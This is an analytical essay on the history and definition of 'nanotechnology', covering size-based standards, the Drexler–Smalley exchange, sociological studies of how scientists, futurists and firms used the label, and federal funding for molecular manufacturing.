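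Roco points out in the same history that every natural and manufactured thing has structure at the nanoscale, so a size limit alone would admit everything. The definition's other condition, that size must make a difference, should prevent this, but people tend to apply only the size limit because it is easier to measure a size than to agree on whether a property is new. Munshi and colleagues complain that scientists were crediting nanotechnology with improvements that ordinary research would have produced, just because some dimension had come near 100 nm. Their examples include cosmetics with ultrafine clay and denser computer chips.

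Roco estimates that in 2010 chips with features under 100 nm brought in about 60 percent of semiconductor revenue, but that chips with new nanoscale behavior accounted for only about 30 percent. By that estimate, a definition based on size alone would have covered twice as much revenue as one that also required new properties. The gap had narrowed by 2020, when he put the two shares at 80–90 percent and 70–80 percent.

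Standards bodies have treated the limit differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary technical standards, kept both parts of the American approach. Roco summarizes its 2010 definition as the control of matter at the nanoscale to use properties that depend on size and structure and differ from those at smaller or larger scales. ISO's current core vocabulary, from 2023, still puts the nanoscale at approximately 1 to 100 nm. The word "approximately" is important because it allows a researcher with an interesting 120 nm particle to stay in the field.

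The European Union needed a more precise definition because manufacturers have to know whether a rule applies to their products. The European Commission therefore defines "nanomaterial" rather than "nanotechnology". Under its 2022 recommendation, a material made up of solid particles qualifies if at least half of them, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nm. Extra rules for very thin fibers and sheets cover materials such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The particles don't need to have novel properties or be made deliberately, so soot can qualify.

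Counting particles by number means a powder can be a nanomaterial even when almost all of its mass is in larger particles. If half the particles are 50 nm across and half are 500 nm, each large particle has a thousand times the volume of a small one, so the small ones make up about a tenth of a percent of the mass. Counting this way may be sensible for safety, because small particles can reach places in the body that large ones can't, but it has little to do with the unifying science that Roco had in mind.

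The Commission's first recommendation, in 2011, cited its scientific advisers' view that the 100 nm limit was a matter of general consensus with no scientific evidence to support it. A conventional limit can still be useful, and many laws contain them. But the case for the broad definition rests on the properties materials have at this scale, so it is weaker when people use the size limit alone.

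### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known dispute over nanotechnology, between Drexler and Smalley, was officially about whether assemblers are possible. It was also about which of them could speak for the field. Smalley had spent years campaigning for a national research program.

Smalley began the exchange in September 2001 with an essay in *Scientific American*, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots". He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). Drexler answered with two open letters in 2003. In the second, he explained that he would not let the matter drop because Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived" (quoted in Salon, 2003). That December *Chemical & Engineering News*, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the first letter with a reply from Smalley and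 one further letter from each man.

Smalley argued that an assembler couldn't control a chemical reaction because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Several atoms move in any reaction, he said, so controlling them all would require many tiny manipulators, which wouldn't fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed handling atoms one by one. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay bonded to one another. He added that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers.

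Smalley focused on the enzymes. He wrote that the ones we know work in water, so a machine that used them could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. Without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would do the work of a solvent by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. The magazine printed his drawing of one such reaction, in which a tool adds carbon to a surface by pushing a reactive group into a strained bond, twisting it 90 degrees and pulling away. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product, and that the reactions that would work reliably made "a very, very short list".

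The main question is how long that list is. Drexler needed only enough working reactions to build a useful range of parts. He relied on theoretical analysis in *Nanosystems* and Smalley relied on his experience as a chemist, but neither reported an experiment that could settle the question.

Each man also accused the other of harming the field. Drexler wrote that false claims of impossibility would fail to calm the public and would expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". He thought such claims also confused the discussion of real security risks, and that American work on molecular manufacturing had suffered because people believed it could not succeed. He asked for an independent scientific review. Smalley had just spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best essays the students had written for his visit assumed that self-replicating nanobots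 were possible. Most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he called on other chemists to help undo the damage.

There is little evidence for either charge. Smalley relied on about thirty essays by pupils who had been set the title "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he couldn't know whether they got the idea of nanobots from Drexler, from *Prey* or from television. Drexler only predicted a backlash. Public fear did not stop the American program from receiving more than $12 billion by 2010, although Smalley could have said that this was partly because people like him had offered reassurance.

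Drexler and Smalley used the word differently. Drexler's first letter quotes Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Smalley meant the research that the NNI paid for. In Drexler's original sense, the nightmare was about nanotechnology itself, so nobody could separate the two. Because the two men meant different things, a verdict on the physics would not have decided who was entitled to the word. Chemists could still call their particles nanotechnology if assemblers were possible, and Drexler's word would still have a meaning if they were impossible, as "perpetual motion machine" does. But Smalley didn't need to win an argument about usage, because if readers believed him about assemblers, they would think only the broad meaning described anything real.

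### What scholars made of the exchange

The philosopher Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, thinks the two men talked past each other because they had no shared standard for judging the answer. Philosophers call this incommensurability, and he finds three kinds of it:

- They used different theories, mechanical in Drexler's case and chemical in Smalley's.
- They had different concepts of an assembler. Drexler described a machine with conveyors and positioning devices, and Smalley thought it would need something like an enzyme.
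- They disagreed about method. Drexler held that a design which breaks no physical law shows that a device is possible, while Smalley wanted effects that someone could produce and detect in a laboratory.

The disagreement about method explains the most, including why Drexler kept referring Smalley to a book and why Smalley refused to accept it as an answer. But the contrast between mechanics and chemistry is too neat. Bueno says that Drexler's last letter left chemistry behind, but the letter discusses solvents, catalysis and side reactions, and Bueno concedes in a note that his picture is a bit rough. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, argues instead that Drexler and his opponents both took inspiration from living systems and described them as machines, but had strikingly different ideas of what those machines are like.

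Bueno also suggests a partial way out. Both sides accept that nobody could build an assembler without suitable instruments, such as the microscopes that let scientists see and move things at this scale. From this he concludes that Smalley was justified in asking for detectable results, though he adds that this doesn't prove Smalley's criticism of assemblers correct. But even if an engineer needs instruments to build a device, it doesn't follow that he needs results from them to show that the device is possible. Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik, some of which were sound long before any rocket could reach orbit. Smalley's demand makes more sense as a test of how much confidence a design deserves, and a funding agency might well want to apply it.

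Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, ask instead why the episode looks like a debate between two sides at all. They treat the letters as boundary work, the sociologists' term for efforts to decide who and what belongs to a field. Both men used *Chemical & Engineering News* for this purpose, but Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine was also using them. They class it among "para-scientific" media, which are close to scientific journals but also address other audiences. In their account, such publications turned a complicated set of uncertainties about nanotechnology into two opposed positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

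The printed exchange gives them considerable support. The headline described a case "for and against", and the introduction treated the physical possibility of assemblers as a yes-or-no question. Yet the letters contain a third possibility. Smalley accepted that a machine with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry in water, but only with a limited range of products. Drexler proposed to start with molecular machines that work in solution and use them to build more capable ones. The two men could have discussed how capable such machines might become.

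## What sociologists and historians found: a label that many groups shaped

Like Kaplan and Radin, other scholars of organizations and technology doubt that the history of "nanotechnology" has only two sides. They have traced who used the word and what each user wanted from it. In their accounts, futurists, officials, scientists, company executives and investors all shaped its meaning, and none of these groups is treated as its owner.

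Drexler and Roco disagree about almost everything in this history, but both give one group a great deal of control. Drexler says a coalition took over a word he had made famous, while Roco says planners gave scattered researchers a common language. If the sociologists are right, both men exaggerate how much control any one group had.

### Two meanings within a year or so

The most detailed history, Granqvist and Laurila's *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (2011), covers the United States from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and members of the futurist community around the Foresight Institute, but relied more on documents because people tend to tidy up the past when they recall it. They read 52 issues of the institute's newsletter, 262 non-research pieces (such as news items and letters) from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional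 hearings, and 327 stories from American newspapers and business publications. They were studying framing, the sociologists' term for presenting a subject so that other people understand it in a particular way, and they found three phases.

In the first period, from 1986 to about 1990, the futurists' frame dominated the news. Futurists presented self-replicating molecular machines as the inevitable result of making things smaller, and expected them to bring enormous benefits and dangers. Few scientists had heard of nanotechnology, and most of those who had regarded it as science fiction.

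But a rival meaning soon appeared. In October 1987, about a year after *Engines of Creation* came out, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was offering money for nanotechnology projects and defined the subject as manufacture and measurement "in the range 0.1 to 100 nm". Richard Jones of Soft Machines writes in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011) that the British trade department began a national nanotechnology program in 1988. In March 1990, the Foresight Institute objected in its newsletter to the "broader, British meaning".

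A public body with money to spend had defined the word by size more than twelve years before the NNI published its own definition, which makes it harder to blame the change on the American program. The laboratory's interest in measurement also seems closer to Taniguchi's precision engineering than to Drexler's assemblers, so this line of usage may have taken little from Drexler except the word's new fame. Granqvist and Laurila rely heavily on Foresight's newsletter for these years, because their material from *Science* and Congress begins in the 1990s. That matters less here than it might elsewhere, since Foresight had no reason to invent a rival to its own definition.

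### Sharing the word in the 1990s

In the second phase, scientists took up the word while the futurists were still promoting it, and for several years the two groups found each other useful. Foresight's conferences grew from a small invitation-only gathering in 1989 to more than 500 people in 2001. Smalley gave keynote talks in 1995 and 1997, and the physicist Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate, spoke in 1998. That year the National Science Foundation and the interagency group planning the NNI sponsored a forum held alongside Foresight's conference. Such guests made the institute look more respectable to journalists and the public.

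Scientists got a word that already excited people. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that the word had become legitimate "probably by the mid-90s", once researchers of Smalley's and Chu's standing were using it. Another admitted that people in the research community had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" to win the funding that Clinton approved in 2000. At a congressional hearing in June 1999, Smalley said that "we are about to enter a golden new era", but in his written testimony he dismissed the futurists' version as having no scientific basis. Ralph Merkle, one of Drexler's closest allies, testified at the same hearing.

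This is good evidence for part of Drexler's argument. Smalley used the language of revolution that had made the word popular, but rejected the machines that were supposed to bring that revolution about. He may well have been sincere, since someone can expect great things of carbon nanotubes without believing in assemblers. Still, he was making Congress a promise on a scale that Drexler had taught people to associate with the word.

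One of the lobbyists said the reason for the NNI was a gap in research funding. The budget of the National Institutes of Health was on course to double over five years, while money for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated. The lobbyist described the NNI as "one way of getting the public in the Congress and elected officials excited" about the physical sciences. Granqvist and Laurila found that several lobbyists were making the case to the White House from 1999. If the lobbyist who gave this reason remembered correctly, the scientists were competing for money mainly with biomedical research, rather than with Drexler's supporters. That supports Drexler's view that a coalition wanted funds, but makes it less likely that the coalition came together to get rid of him.

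### The futurists leave the room

The third phase began with the NNI. Public funding for nanotechnology research rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union. Bill Joy's essay appeared a few months after Clinton's announcement, and the futurists' talk of revolution, which had helped win support for the program, started to look like a threat to it. By November 2000 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block was telling *Science* that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe".

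The separation took a few years. In April 2003 Christine Peterson of Foresight and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified to Congress on the societal implications of nanotechnology, and their long-term scenarios dominated the discussion. In December the NNI held a workshop on the same subject with no futurists present, and the workshop's report largely dismissed their concerns. Futurists did not appear at any of the later hearings that Granqvist and Laurila examined.

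Foresight changed its message in response. Peterson and Drexler said that the institute should emphasize self-replication less if it wanted to be taken seriously. In October 2005 it relaunched with the mission "to ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology" and added near-term applications to its program. Foresight had complained about the broad British meaning of "nanotechnology" in 1990, but some of its work now fell under that meaning.

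The scientists' boundary work succeeded in the funding agencies but only partly outside them, where the general public was slower to change its view of nanotechnology. Crichton's novel *Prey* had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies, and no statement by chemists reached an audience that large. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that scientists who borrow a popular idea gain access to money but lose some control, because the original meaning survives where they have little influence.

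### Grodal's cycle of widening and narrowing

Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities from the early 1980s to 2005: futurists, government officials, service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists. She separates a field's social boundary (roughly, who belongs to it) from its symbolic boundary (roughly, what its name covers). Her main finding is that the futurists and officials first widened both boundaries themselves, to attract money and cultural standing, and tried to narrow them only later, when newcomers arrived.

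Grodal sorts communities by how strongly they identified with the field, and calls the futurists and officials "core" and the other three, including the scientists, "peripheral". Drexler's supporters had built an institute around the word "nanotechnology", while most scientists who worked at the nanoscale in the early 2000s still thought of themselves as chemists, physicists or whatever they had been before. Granqvist and Laurila, who describe the groups' standing in science, instead call the futurists a peripheral movement and the scientists the established power.

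Each stage of her cycle can be matched to an event, though the matching is a matter of interpretation. Most of the examples below come from Granqvist and Laurila.

**The core communities widen the field.** Foresight brought established scientists into its circle by awarding its Feynman Prizes from 1993 and giving Smalley a platform in 1995. Officials did something similar on a larger scale with the NNI, whose definition had room for researchers from most of the natural sciences. Foresight fits this pattern only partly. It welcomed new people but had been defending the narrow meaning since at least 1990, so it seems to have widened the social boundary much more willingly than the symbolic one. The best evidence for symbolic widening is a regular section in its newsletter, "Steps towards Nanotechnology", which encouraged readers to see other people's laboratory work as part of Foresight's project.

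**More resources attract newcomers.** American universities had about a dozen nanotechnology research centers in 2000. Within a few years, almost every major university that taught natural sciences had a center or a program.

**Some of the newcomers stretch the meaning.** Business directories are a good example. The management scholar Jennifer Woolley found in 2007 that only 298 of 1,682 companies listed in five nanotechnology directories, fewer than one in five, had any nanotechnology capability. A publisher or consultant who sells services to an industry benefits when the industry looks large, and each new entry makes the next one easier to justify, a self-reinforcing cycle in Grodal's terms.

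**The core communities feel threatened.** In March 1998 Peterson wrote in Foresight's newsletter that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". She thought her side would have to keep adopting new names. Her complaint came almost two years before Clinton announced the NNI, and well before the largest sums arrived, so the stages evidently overlapped.

**Some tried to narrow the field again.** During the 1990s, Foresight insisted that "molecular nanotechnology" meant molecular machinery and not everything of a certain size. Officials could point to the NNI's requirement that small size produce new properties. Neither effort seems to have restrained companies much, since firms with no nanoscale capability were still using the word freely in the mid-2000s.

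The cycle explains Peterson's complaint about "wannabes" very well, but it explains the December 2003 workshop less well. Officials and futurists both belonged to the core, but only the officials had a budget, and they held the workshop without the futurists. By then, scientists from the supposed periphery had spent three years attacking the futurists in public. The futurists had tried to control who could claim the word and had ended up outside the official discussion of it.

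### Why companies used the word, or avoided it

If capture took place, some of the newcomers must have gained from the word itself and not only from their results. The best evidence on this comes from business. For *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives at 51 companies between 2004 and 2006. More than three-quarters of the companies were start-ups, and about seven in ten were in North America, with the rest in northern Europe. The researchers also checked whether each company's products and technology worked at 1 to 100 nanometers, which was true of 31 companies and not of the other 20.

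The executives followed three strategies. Just over a third claimed the label, putting "nano" in the company's name or calling the business a nanotechnology company. About a quarter avoided it, for example by asking directories to remove their companies. The largest group, almost 40 percent, hedged. "We can play the nano card as we see fit," said one chief executive, whom Granqvist and colleagues call Halle. She used her company's full name, which contained "Nano", when she wanted some excitement, and only the initials with other audiences.

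Sixty-one percent of the executives chose a strategy for using the label that didn't match their firm's capabilities. Among those whose firms worked at the nanoscale, 46 percent claimed the label and 54 percent hedged or avoided it. Among those whose firms didn't, 25 percent claimed it and 46 percent hedged.

Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between capability and strategy (χ² = 2.56, with 2 degrees of freedom). If there were no relationship, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 28 percent of the time. The result is weak evidence of a connection, but a sample of 59 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the gap between 46 and 25 percent is in the expected direction. The researchers conclude that capability probably contributes to the choice of strategy but doesn't explain it.

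They argue that the choice depended on how executives saw the word. An executive was more likely to claim it if she thought it fit her company plausibly and would bring in money or attention. One executive, called Dean in the study, avoided the label himself but said that "investors will invest in everything that has the word 'nano' in it", because no investor wanted to be remembered for turning down the next Intel. Other executives worried that investors would take "nano" to mean a company without products. About half feared that the word had raised unrealistic expectations.

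Grodal and Granqvist (2014) found in *Great Expectations* that people's emotional responses to what they heard about nanotechnology also played an important part in whether they joined the field.

The executive called Clark is the closest example of the relabeling Drexler complained about. His company had made the same kinds of products for 50 years. After "nanotechnology" became a recognized field, he said, "we could say that nanotechnology is exactly what we do". If those products depended on structures of 1 to 100 nanometers, his claim was true by the official definition, and he had no reason to think he was taking anything from Drexler.

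Outsiders also applied the label without asking. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said that investors, consultants or the press called their company a nanotechnology firm, and the share was almost the same whether or not the firm had the technology. The researchers chose only companies that already had some association with nanotechnology, so these percentages don't describe industry as a whole. But they do show that an executive could end up in the field without deciding to enter it. They also show that some executives who could have truthfully claimed the label thought it would hurt them, which is hard to explain if people simply adopted the word because it was valuable.

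### An umbrella that nobody held

Scholars of science policy call a word like this an umbrella term. It gives politicians one large promise to support and lets many research groups connect their work to that promise. Because the term is vague, a legislator can vote for "nanotechnology" without choosing between catalysts and transistors, and a chemist can join the program without changing her research. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) observed that knowledgeable people still disagreed about how to define nanotechnology but had come to agree that it would transform society.

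Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology who has written on umbrella terms, explains more generally how such arrangements form. In *Processes of entanglement*, he uses the idea of a boundary object, something defined loosely enough for different groups to share while each works with a stricter version of its own. The standard example is a bird species, which connects biologists, bird watchers and museums. "Nanotechnology" fits well. Drexler's supporters used the word to mean molecular machinery, a catalyst chemist used it to mean particles of a certain size, and officials used it to mean a federal program, but all of them could attend the same forum in 1998.

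Over time such groups become entangled, by which Rip means that they can no longer move independently, even if they are enemies. Scientists could not simply discard the futurists' meaning after 2000, because the public still knew it, and the futurists had to take account of the NNI's meaning, because it now governed funding and most of the research. Rip argues that nobody can attribute the outcome of such a process to one participant's intentions.

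He also stresses timing. The insurer Munich Re published a report on the risks of nanotechnology in 2002 and got almost no response. Two years later another insurer, Swiss Re, warned that nanoparticles might resemble asbestos, and companies and regulators had to take the risk seriously. Timing may also partly explain why Britain's size-based definition of 1987 had so little influence while the American one of 2000 spread around the world. By 2000 many more scientists were using the word and more governments were ready to compete in the field. The NNI also had far more money.

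Jones reaches a similar view by a different argument. He thinks nanotechnology never became a single scientific field, so it is a mistake to ask when the field began. He calls it a "socio-political project", created less by scientists than "imposed on" them by political and cultural forces. In the decades before this project, the United States and Britain had lost many of the corporate laboratories that connected university science to industry. Bell Labs, for instance, shrank after the American telephone monopoly that paid for it broke up in 1984. Universities were under growing pressure to produce patents and start-up companies, and physicists could see biologists getting rich from theirs. Nanotechnology's large promises suited the universities and the physicists, and also governments, which wanted a successor to biotechnology and the internet.

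Sharing the nanotechnology label helped both speculative and practical fields. Some fields, such as molecular electronics, which tries to build circuits from single molecules, had many promises but few products. The physicist John Hopfield wrote in 1992 that molecular electronics suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". Other fields, such as the making of fine powders for sunscreen, had products but no glamour. Drexler described how such fields gained excitement from the label when he accused specialists of borrowing the Feynman mystique. In Jones's account, the practical fields also made the speculative ones more believable.

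Jones says that this is a personal view and not a systematic study. He was not a neutral observer, because he had argued for a position in several of the debates and advised a funding agency. "Imposed" is also too strong, since Smalley and other scientists campaigned for the American program and helped Roco's group plan it. The word fits better for the thousands of researchers who had no part in the planning and found that grant applications went more smoothly with "nano" in them.

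Here too he rejects the story that scientists hijacked Drexler's program, this time because it treats many separate fields as one body with one plan. But he writes that the word's wide use is "undoubtedly due to" Drexler, and that leaving him out of popular histories, as some writers have done, is "a serious mistake".

### Does shared authorship excuse the exclusion?

This research considerably weakens the idea that someone stole the word. The broad meaning was in official use in Britain by 1987. Foresight spent much of the 1990s inviting established scientists to its meetings and benefited from their prestige. Companies adopted the label later, often reluctantly. Many of the people who spread it were investors and consultants with no interest in the argument about assemblers.

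However, it is easy to overstate the futurists' part in widening the field. Inviting Smalley to give a talk didn't commit Foresight to his definition, and its newsletter had objected to the broad meaning five years before he first spoke. Grodal's finding that futurists widened the word's meaning, as well as the group of people they welcomed, is stronger evidence against Drexler, but it is hard to reconcile with that objection. A reasonable reading is that the futurists wanted a bigger movement for the same goal and misjudged what the new members would do with the name.

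Shared authorship also doesn't justify what happened after 2000. If nobody owned the word, Drexler had no right to stop chemists from using it, and the chemists had no right to decide that his meaning was no longer legitimate. The people who called him part of a lunatic fringe needed to argue instead that his proposal was unsound. They may have been right about that, but the history of a label isn't evidence for it.

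The organizers of the December 2003 workshop had a better reason available. At the April hearing, talk of machine intelligence escaping human control had displaced discussion of more immediate risks, such as the possible toxicity of nanotubes, which the chemist Vicki Colvin had come to discuss. An official who wanted useful advice on substances already in production could fairly decide to spend less time on the distant future, but could have done so with some futurists in the audience. Granqvist and Laurila record only that futurists were absent, not whether anyone turned them away.

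The agreement among these scholars is also weaker evidence than it looks. Granqvist or Grodal worked on all of the interview and archive studies described here, so the studies don't independently confirm one another. Rip and Jones offer interpretations. An account in which many groups each did something is hard to disprove, because almost any event will fit it. Its value lies in specific points that could have turned out otherwise, such as the date of the British definition and the weak link between what companies made and what they called themselves.

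Rip's claim that no one participant can be credited with the outcome is convincing for how ordinary people and companies came to use the word, but much less so for specific decisions by individuals. For example, the officials who chose a definition for the NNI that left room for molecular manufacturing could also have made room for it in the program of the NNI's workshops.

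## Whether the broad definition cost molecular manufacturing its funding

Drexler's supporters might have tolerated a vague word and exclusion from workshops if the federal government had funded research on molecular manufacturing, but it funded little or none. From 2001 to 2009, federal agencies spent more than $10 billion on what they called nanotechnology. The broad definition seriously harmed Drexler's proposal if some of that money would otherwise have gone to it. If not, his supporters lost much less from the dispute over the word than they believed.

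### Where the money went

*Will Small be Beautiful?*, by the historian McCray (2005), puts federal spending on nanotechnology at about $115 million in fiscal year 1997, before the NNI existed. The totals below for 2001 to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026).

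| Fiscal year | Federal spending on nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2001 | $464 million |
| 2005 | $1,200 million |
| 2010 | $1,913 million |
| 2015 | $1,488 million (estimate) |
| 2024 | $2,248 million |
| 2025 | $2,122 million (estimate) |
| 2026 | $1,449 million (request) |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the totals from 2024 on include some NASA programs that earlier totals left out. The total since 2001, including the 2026 request, is nearly $47 billion.

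Each agency in the NNI draws up its own budget, and officials then add together the parts they count as nanotechnology. So the NNI has never had a central fund from which someone could have taken the share meant for assemblers.

No official figure exists for the share that went to molecular manufacturing. The NNI reports its spending under five headings: foundational research, applications, infrastructure, education and responsible development. Catalysts and transistors have no heading of their own either, so the lack of one for molecular manufacturing doesn't show that it went unfunded. The projects are more informative. The 2026 supplement lists a sample of work that small businesses did with federal money in 2023, and none of it resembles a molecular factory. The sample includes ultradark coatings for telescopes, anti-fog coatings for space helmets and peptides for controlling invasive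 ants.

For the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk, Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis wrote that no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed. Richard Jones replied in the comments that scientists had done a lot of work on using scanning probes to cause chemical reactions, "no doubt some of it funded by the much-maligned NNI". He also pointed out that Drexler himself now saw DNA structures as the way forward, and that this work built on methods academic nanotechnologists had been developing for years.

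Both men could be right, since Keiper was talking about work on Drexler's factory and Jones about work on tools and techniques that might someday help build one. But Jones was guessing about who had paid for the probe experiments, and neither man gave a count of grants.

### A study of manufacturing becomes a study of self-assembly

In 2003 Congress came close to ordering an official judgment on Drexler's proposal. That February, Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced a bill to put the federal nanotechnology program into law. At a House Science Committee hearing in April, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute suggested that the technical community carry out a feasibility study, according to a summary of the session. The House passed the bill on May 7 by 405 votes to 19. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that most of the debate was about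 nanotechnology's possible effects on society.

One version of the legislation called for a study of the technical merits of "molecular manufacturing" and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda, according to The New Atlantis. The original House text also used the phrase "self-replication", according to a *U.S. News* article by James Pethokoukis quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

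The Senate took up its own bill in November, and President Bush signed it on December 3. By then the clause had changed, and the version in the U.S. Code requires the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to find out whether "molecular self-assembly" is technically feasible as a way of making materials and devices.

The new phrase sounds similar but refers to something else. In self-assembly, molecules drift in a liquid until they stick where they fit. Drexler's machines would carry each molecule to a chosen place. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes, so nobody needed a study to find out whether it was possible. A newsletter quoted on Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* page compared such a study to studying whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Its writers had at first attributed the change to politicians who confused self-assembly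 with assemblers.

The available evidence suggests that the study was removed deliberately. The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance admitted to a reporter that the trade group had approached the staff of Senator John McCain to have the study removed. McCain chaired the committee that handled the Senate bill. The group's president, Modzelewski, made fun of people who thought that "some devious cabal" had pulled the study. But he also told Pethokoukis that neither "the legitimate scientific community" nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He said the new study might look at some aspects of molecular manufacturing, "but knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it".

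This is fairly good evidence that a trade group asked for the change, though it comes secondhand from an article that argued for restoring the study. It does not show that McCain's staff acted because of the request, and neither account names a scientist or an NNI official who asked for the change. Modzelewski's remark about scientists was also oddly timed, since *Chemical & Engineering News* put the debate between Drexler and Smalley on its cover that same week.

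The change to the clause, whoever made it, did not redirect any research money. The act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The agencies it left out, including the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, together accounted for 46 percent of NNI spending in 2003. Drexler's supporters lost the chance of an official verdict that an agency might later have used to justify a program.

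### What the National Research Council found

They still got much of that verdict. The study committee held a workshop in February 2005 and then chose a broader question than the one in the law. It asked whether people could develop manufacturing systems that build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) presents the committee's findings.

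The committee went further for a technical reason. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. Suppose each part has a 99.9 percent chance of joining correctly and a single error ruins the product. A structure of 100 parts comes out right about 90 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 parts about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 parts, fewer than one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. A manufacturer of anything complicated therefore has to sort parts, restrict how they move or add some other control. The committee found no "bright line" between self-assembly and these more elaborate processes, so even with the narrower wording it came back toward Drexler's subject.

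The committee neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's proposal. It wrote that his technical arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. To make large objects, the machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. Drexler had argued in *Nanosystems* that all this was attainable. The committee answered that no one could yet reliably predict the error rates, speeds or efficiencies of such systems, or even which reactions they could carry out. It did not confirm Drexler's claims, but it also did not support Smalley's view that assemblers could not work.

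In the 1990s, Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used a probe tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and an Australian project later used the method to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental barrier to patterning matter at atomic dimensions, but it described the experiments as slow and very difficult. It estimated that mainstream chip-making would also reach atomic scale in about 40 years if manufacturers kept halving their smallest features every five years. (Eight halvings take 90 nm, the industry's standard at the time, down to about 0.35 nm.) It added that the silicon transistor would stop working before then.

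The passage most damaging to Drexler concerns computer models. A model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it with tools that don't exist yet. The committee wrote that arguments based on such models "do not yet constitute a research strategy".

It suggested that, to develop one, researchers from the relevant fields look for directions that biochemists weren't already pursuing, define the first experiments critical to the long-term goal, and outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful in their own right. It also suggested funding investigators who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". The committee did not propose any particular experiment or budget.

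Drexler's side mainly took encouragement from the National Academies report. The Foresight Institute ran the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Drexler ended his own summary, which Keiper quoted and thought fair, by saying that research in this direction "deserves support". The committee did favor funding experiments, but it also remarked that the theoretical work was not yet a research plan, which Drexler's summary omits.

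Little seems to have come of the committee's recommendations. Keiper wrote at the time of the Feynman anniversary that the federal government had not funded even the basic experiments the committee called for. The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 to renew the nanotechnology act, but the Senate took no action, and later bills also failed. Agencies kept funding nanotechnology from their ordinary budgets, but supporters of molecular manufacturing lost an obvious chance to write a follow-up program into law. The Energy Department did later support some work under the name "atomically precise manufacturing".

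### How a large goal gave way to smaller ones

In *How does a Grand Challenge become Displaced?* (2017), Grodal and O'Mahony treat molecular manufacturing as a "grand challenge", an ambitious goal that no single group can reach alone. They find that the strategies that won support for this goal also helped to replace it with more modest ones, an explanation that doesn't require hostile lobbyists. They argue that scholars had studied how people rally different groups behind a goal, but had paid too little attention to what those groups do once they support it. In the blog post *Field mobilization and how little we know… #PhD*, Hudson (2018) quotes the paper and describes it as the story of how the "short-term needs of funders/boosters" cut a big dream down to size.

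McCray's history gives examples of how this could happen. In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that "molecule-by-molecule control" could become the basis of cleaner and more efficient manufacturing. Six years later Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray thinks came "straight from Drexler's writings". By the summer of 2000 the NNI had a detailed plan, whose "Grand Challenges" included nanostructured materials, nanoelectronics and biological sensors.

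A promise large enough to interest Congress also interested chemists, physicists and chip makers. Each group needed goals that its own members could reach in the few years a grant lasts. Molecular manufacturing could be neglected without anyone deciding to drop it, because everyone who joined had other work to do.

This account differs from Drexler's 2004 argument in treating the loss as a result of successful campaigning, including his own. But it doesn't show whether the original goal was sound. Allies may abandon a sound goal because easier ones suit them better, or an unsound one because nobody can make progress on it, and the two cases would look much the same from outside.

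### Did anyone divert the money?

Diverting money means spending it on something other than its intended purpose. If that happened here, budget documents or committee reports from the period should show that Congress intended some of the money for molecular manufacturing. Agency files might also contain good proposals that officials rejected for reasons unrelated to their merit.

The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision. At the time, the White House website said parts could possibly be made "by assembling them on an atom-by-atom basis", and some members of Congress talked the same way. Such hopes very likely won the program at least some votes.

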